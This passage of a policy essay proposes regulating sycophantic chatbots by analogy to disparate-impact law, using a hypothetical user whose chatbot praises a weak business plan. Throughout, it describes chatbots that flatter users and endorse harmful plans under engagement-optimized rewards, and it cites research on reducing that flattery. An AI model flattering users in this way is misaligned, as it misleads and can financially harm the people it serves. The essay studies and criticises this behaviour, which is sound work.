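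The monitor argued that a real difference can still be too small to matter in practice. I find that persuasive, but using the range of uncertainty as the tolerance means that poor measurement widens the tolerance. With only 100 requests, A's range would extend about eight points each way, so a version with a usefulness of 73 would qualify.

It would be better to base the tolerance on the losses a company accepts elsewhere. Relman Colfax gives the example of a lender that tolerates a 5% deterioration in a model before rebuilding it, and could apply the same limit to alternative models. For version A, 5% of 80 is four points, so B would pass and C would fail. A developer that released a cheaper model last year, knowing it was two points less useful, could hardly argue that losing one point to reduce flattery is unacceptable.

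Some definitions allow no loss of performance. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a statistical test for whether a less discriminatory algorithm exists, and requires the alternative to be at least as accurate for both groups. The test starts from the hypothesis that no such alternative exists, so weak evidence favours the company. Relman Colfax warns that companies that insist on equal performance will rarely if ever adopt an alternative, because they have optimized the existing model for the measure used in the comparison. But the firm accepts that a court might require equal performance.

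### Who should search

Black and colleagues argue that the company should look for the alternative. For most prediction problems, developers can build many models that are about equally accurate but affect groups differently, which researchers call model multiplicity. A less discriminatory model therefore almost always exists. The company is in the best position to find it because it already trains and compares many versions, while the people suing it usually lack the data, money and access. Even with Upstart's cooperation, its monitor needed most of two years to identify viable alternatives, and Upstart changed its model before the monitor could recommend one.

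Under this proposal, a company would have to show at the second step that it made a reasonable search for alternatives before using its model. It would record what it tried and why it stopped. It couldn't count money already spent on the existing model as a reason to keep it. The more severe the disparity, the more it would have to spend on the search. At the third step, the plaintiff could still propose an alternative the company had missed.

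A duty to search requires a company to prove only what it did, which is much easier than proving that no better model exists. This responds to the objection that the test forces companies to prove a negative. In 2013 the US housing department left the burden with plaintiffs so that neither side would have to prove a negative.

The argument for a duty to search is at least as strong for chatbots, because no regulator can routinely retrain a leading company's model. How extensive a search is reasonable should depend on what the company controls. A start-up that builds on someone else's model might only have to compare several system prompts, while the model's developer could compare rewards and training data.

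### What less sycophantic versions cost

Evidence suggests that a search is often affordable. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to reduce sycophancy and nine other faults in small open models. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, and each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on one powerful chip. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, for a total of at most about $960 per fault before hardware.

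For every fault, the best method improved scores on a test that the agents had never seen. The researchers rejected any method that clearly lowered scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The reduction in sycophancy was useful but far from complete. In two runs of the full system, the agents closed about 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model's scores and perfect scores.

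Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on an early version of a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, an agent tested more than 50 solutions for all ten faults together. The best one needed only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on a simulated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This result doesn't isolate sycophancy, but it suggests that such fixes can take little time and training data in large models too.

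Researchers have also reduced sycophancy in other ways. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, replaced the usual single reward with separate rewards, so that the model learned to resist user pressure without ignoring evidence. Sycophancy fell in all five models they trained, by up to 17 points on one outside test. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes earlier methods, such as training a model on invented questions that separate the facts from the user's opinion.

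Some methods of reducing sycophancy don't require retraining. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) told models to consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. This reduced sycophancy to nearly zero in their tests of six models, and the models still responded to real evidence. Telling a model not to be sycophantic had a moderate effect and sometimes backfired.

A developer can reasonably reply that these studies didn't measure everything its users value. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may harm abilities they didn't test. For example, *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that a model trained not to give in may also fail to revise its answers when it should. The measure of usefulness should therefore include conversations in which the user is right. If Maya returns with 60 paying subscribers, the chatbot should give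 a more optimistic assessment of her plan.

### Why good test results may not carry over

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, show that measured scores alone can't identify a genuine alternative. For example, a lending rule could approve everyone in the old data who repaid and everyone in the new data. It would be perfectly accurate on the old data and treat all groups equally on the new data, but no bank could use it. Similarly, a regulator could produce a chatbot that answers the test prompts candidly because it has memorized them.

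They therefore define an alternative by its projected performance. A court must be able to reasonably expect the alternative to be at least as accurate as the original on future cases, with a significantly smaller disparity. This involves judgment. For example, a court should be suspicious of one that is much more complicated than the original, because complicated models are more likely to fit past data by accident.

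Accidental gains are also likely when someone compares many versions. Suppose a regulator tests 20 versions on 100 prompts each, and every version truly endorses 40% of harmful plans. By chance alone, the lowest score will average about 31%. That is nine points below the true rate, enough to satisfy a five-point margin, although the version is no better than the others. With 1,000 prompts each, the accidental gain would be only about three points. The regulator should also retest the winner on new prompts before relying on the result.

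The same problem affects companies that search in good faith. Laufer and colleagues trained 10,000 variations of several models that predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They simulated a company that tries up to 100 variations, picks the one with the smallest gap between groups, and uses it on new data. With one type of model, this reduced the gap by about one percentage point and slightly improved overall performance. But the chosen variation also had the smallest gap on the new data in only 37% of searches.

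Laufer and colleagues conclude that it may be unwise to punish companies for having considered and rejected a model that later proves less discriminatory. Black and colleagues treat a rejected model as possible evidence against the company. These positions are compatible if the court considers the test scores the company had when it chose. If A and B scored the same, choosing A was an honest mistake. If B's rate of endorsing harmful plans was 18 points lower, the developer has to explain why it chose A.

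Results from real use can justify a change even when the developer isn't to blame for them. A court could base penalties on what the developer could have learned before release, and use all the available data to decide which version the developer must offer from now on.

### Where the analogy strains

Discrimination law compares groups of people under the same policy, such as men and women who take the same test. Sycophancy has no protected class, and a chatbot may flatter everyone equally, so the test has to compare versions of the chatbot instead. Nothing in that comparison corresponds to the four-fifths rule. The reason for liability also differs, because *Griggs* concerned barriers that added to earlier racial injustice, while a flattering chatbot is more like a badly designed ladder. In that respect, the third step is closer to American product-liability law, where many states let an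 injured person win by showing that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer.

There is also no accepted neutral level of agreement. Equal pass rates are a natural reference point in a hiring case, but nobody knows what percentage of short stories a chatbot should praise. Comparing two versions partly avoids this problem, because a court only has to decide which is better. But it can't assume that less agreement is always better. A chatbot that rejects every plan endorses no harmful ones, so the test must include sound plans too. If A endorses 95% of sound plans and C endorses 60%, much of C's apparent candour is discouragement of sound plans.

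Few applicants want an employer to use a biased test, but many users want a chatbot to agree with them. If the satisfaction they get from flattery counts as usefulness, it can again be used to justify the flattery. But a labelled "cheerleader" setting would give these users what they want, so their wishes don't make it necessary to flatter everyone else.

A hiring test usually serves one kind of job, but a chatbot serves millions of people for thousands of purposes, so an average can hide which uses got worse. Suppose 20% of requests concern personal problems. If B is five points less useful for those and equally useful for everything else, its average falls by only one point. For a similar problem, Upstart's monitor had a rule against recommending a model that helped one group by creating significant new disparities for another. A regulator could likewise report results by topic and set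 a tolerance for each.

Suppose people have a billion conversations with the chatbot, and one in 10,000 involves a harmful plan. B would endorse about 18,000 fewer of those plans than A, but its one-point loss in usefulness means it would handle about 10 million fewer ordinary requests well. That is more than 500 small failures for each endorsement it avoids. The trade is clearly worthwhile if the failures are dull recipes and the plans involve stopping medication, but probably not if the plans are unwise haircuts. A regulator should therefore allow a larger loss of usefulness when the harm is more serious, instead of setting a fixed tolerance.

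Finally, a chatbot may change several times before a case ends, and an order to replace A with B would be useless if the company had already withdrawn both. Relman Colfax dealt with this by recommending a method for Upstart to apply to each new model. A court could similarly order a developer to search for alternatives before every major release.

### Three ways to combine the standards

A law could use both frameworks. It could forbid sycophancy that has either a bad purpose or a bad effect, as California's June 2026 draft did in a narrower form. It could base liability on effects and use intent only to set the penalty. Or it could presume that a developer harmed its users if it used an engagement-optimized reward, and require the developer to prove otherwise.

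The table applies each approach to Maya's houseplant plan. It assumes that what happens to her is typical of users with similar plans, that any developer with an engagement reward knew that praise prolongs use, and that a less sycophantic alternative was available.

| Case | Purpose or effect | Effect for liability, intent for penalties | Presumption from engagement rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer rewards engagement. The chatbot applauds, and Maya loses her savings. | Violation | Violation with a higher penalty | Violation, because the developer can't disprove the harm |
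| The developer rewards engagement. The chatbot applauds, but Maya asks her sister and keeps her job. | Violation | No violation | No violation if the developer can prove that the applause is harmless |
| The developer rewards engagement, but the chatbot tells Maya that the plan is weak. | Violation if purpose alone is enough | No violation | No violation once the developer shows that the chatbot is candid |
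| A careful developer rewards rated quality. The chatbot applauds, and Maya loses her savings. | Violation | Violation with an ordinary penalty | Violation only if the regulator proves the harm itself |
| A careful developer rewards rated quality. The chatbot applauds, but Maya laughs it off. | No violation | No violation | No violation |

A "purpose or effect" test covers the most cases because the regulator can win by proving either one. It can also punish a developer for a bad purpose even when its chatbot gave Maya good advice, which seems wasteful. A legislature could avoid this by requiring a sycophantic reply as well as a bad purpose.

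Basing liability on effects means a company can be required to change without a long argument about its motives first. Suppose praise causes 400 extra resignations, as in the earlier example of 10,000 users, and a law for adults copies California's maximum penalties. The developer would owe up to $2 million if it was negligent and up to $6 million if it acted intentionally. Effect claims can also help uncover intent. *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI* notes that impact lawsuits give plaintiffs access to company records, which may reveal deliberate discrimination they couldn't have alleged at the start. Under any effect standard, however, a developer whose manipulation fails pays nothing.

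A presumption helps most when harm is likely but hard to prove. The developer chose a reward that could favour flattery, and it can test the consequences more easily than anyone else. For example, it could retrain the chatbot without the reward. If praise of weak plans fell only from 40% to 39%, that would be good evidence that the reward wasn't the cause. The presumption should shift the burden of persuasion to the developer, because otherwise a manager's testimony might be enough to defeat it.

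The trigger would be hard to define. It would have to cover engagement rewards that go by other names, and companies that choose releases based on user retention. It's less clear whether approval signals should count. A court might reasonably treat Meta's hearts as an engagement reward, because they helped predict whether people would return, but a thumbs-up button that a company adds only to find mistakes shouldn't count. The presumption could also be unfair to small companies that can't afford retraining, although they could rebut it with a user trial.

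One law can combine liability for effects, higher penalties for intent and the presumption. If Maya's developer had rewarded next-day returns, the court would presume that the resulting flattery harms users. The developer would be liable unless it disproved this or showed that it needed the reward, and the regulator could rebut a claim of need by pointing to version B. The penalty would depend on whether managers knew that praise was bringing people back. If the developer had rewarded only rated quality, the regulator would have to prove the harm with a trial of its own, but it could still use version B to win.
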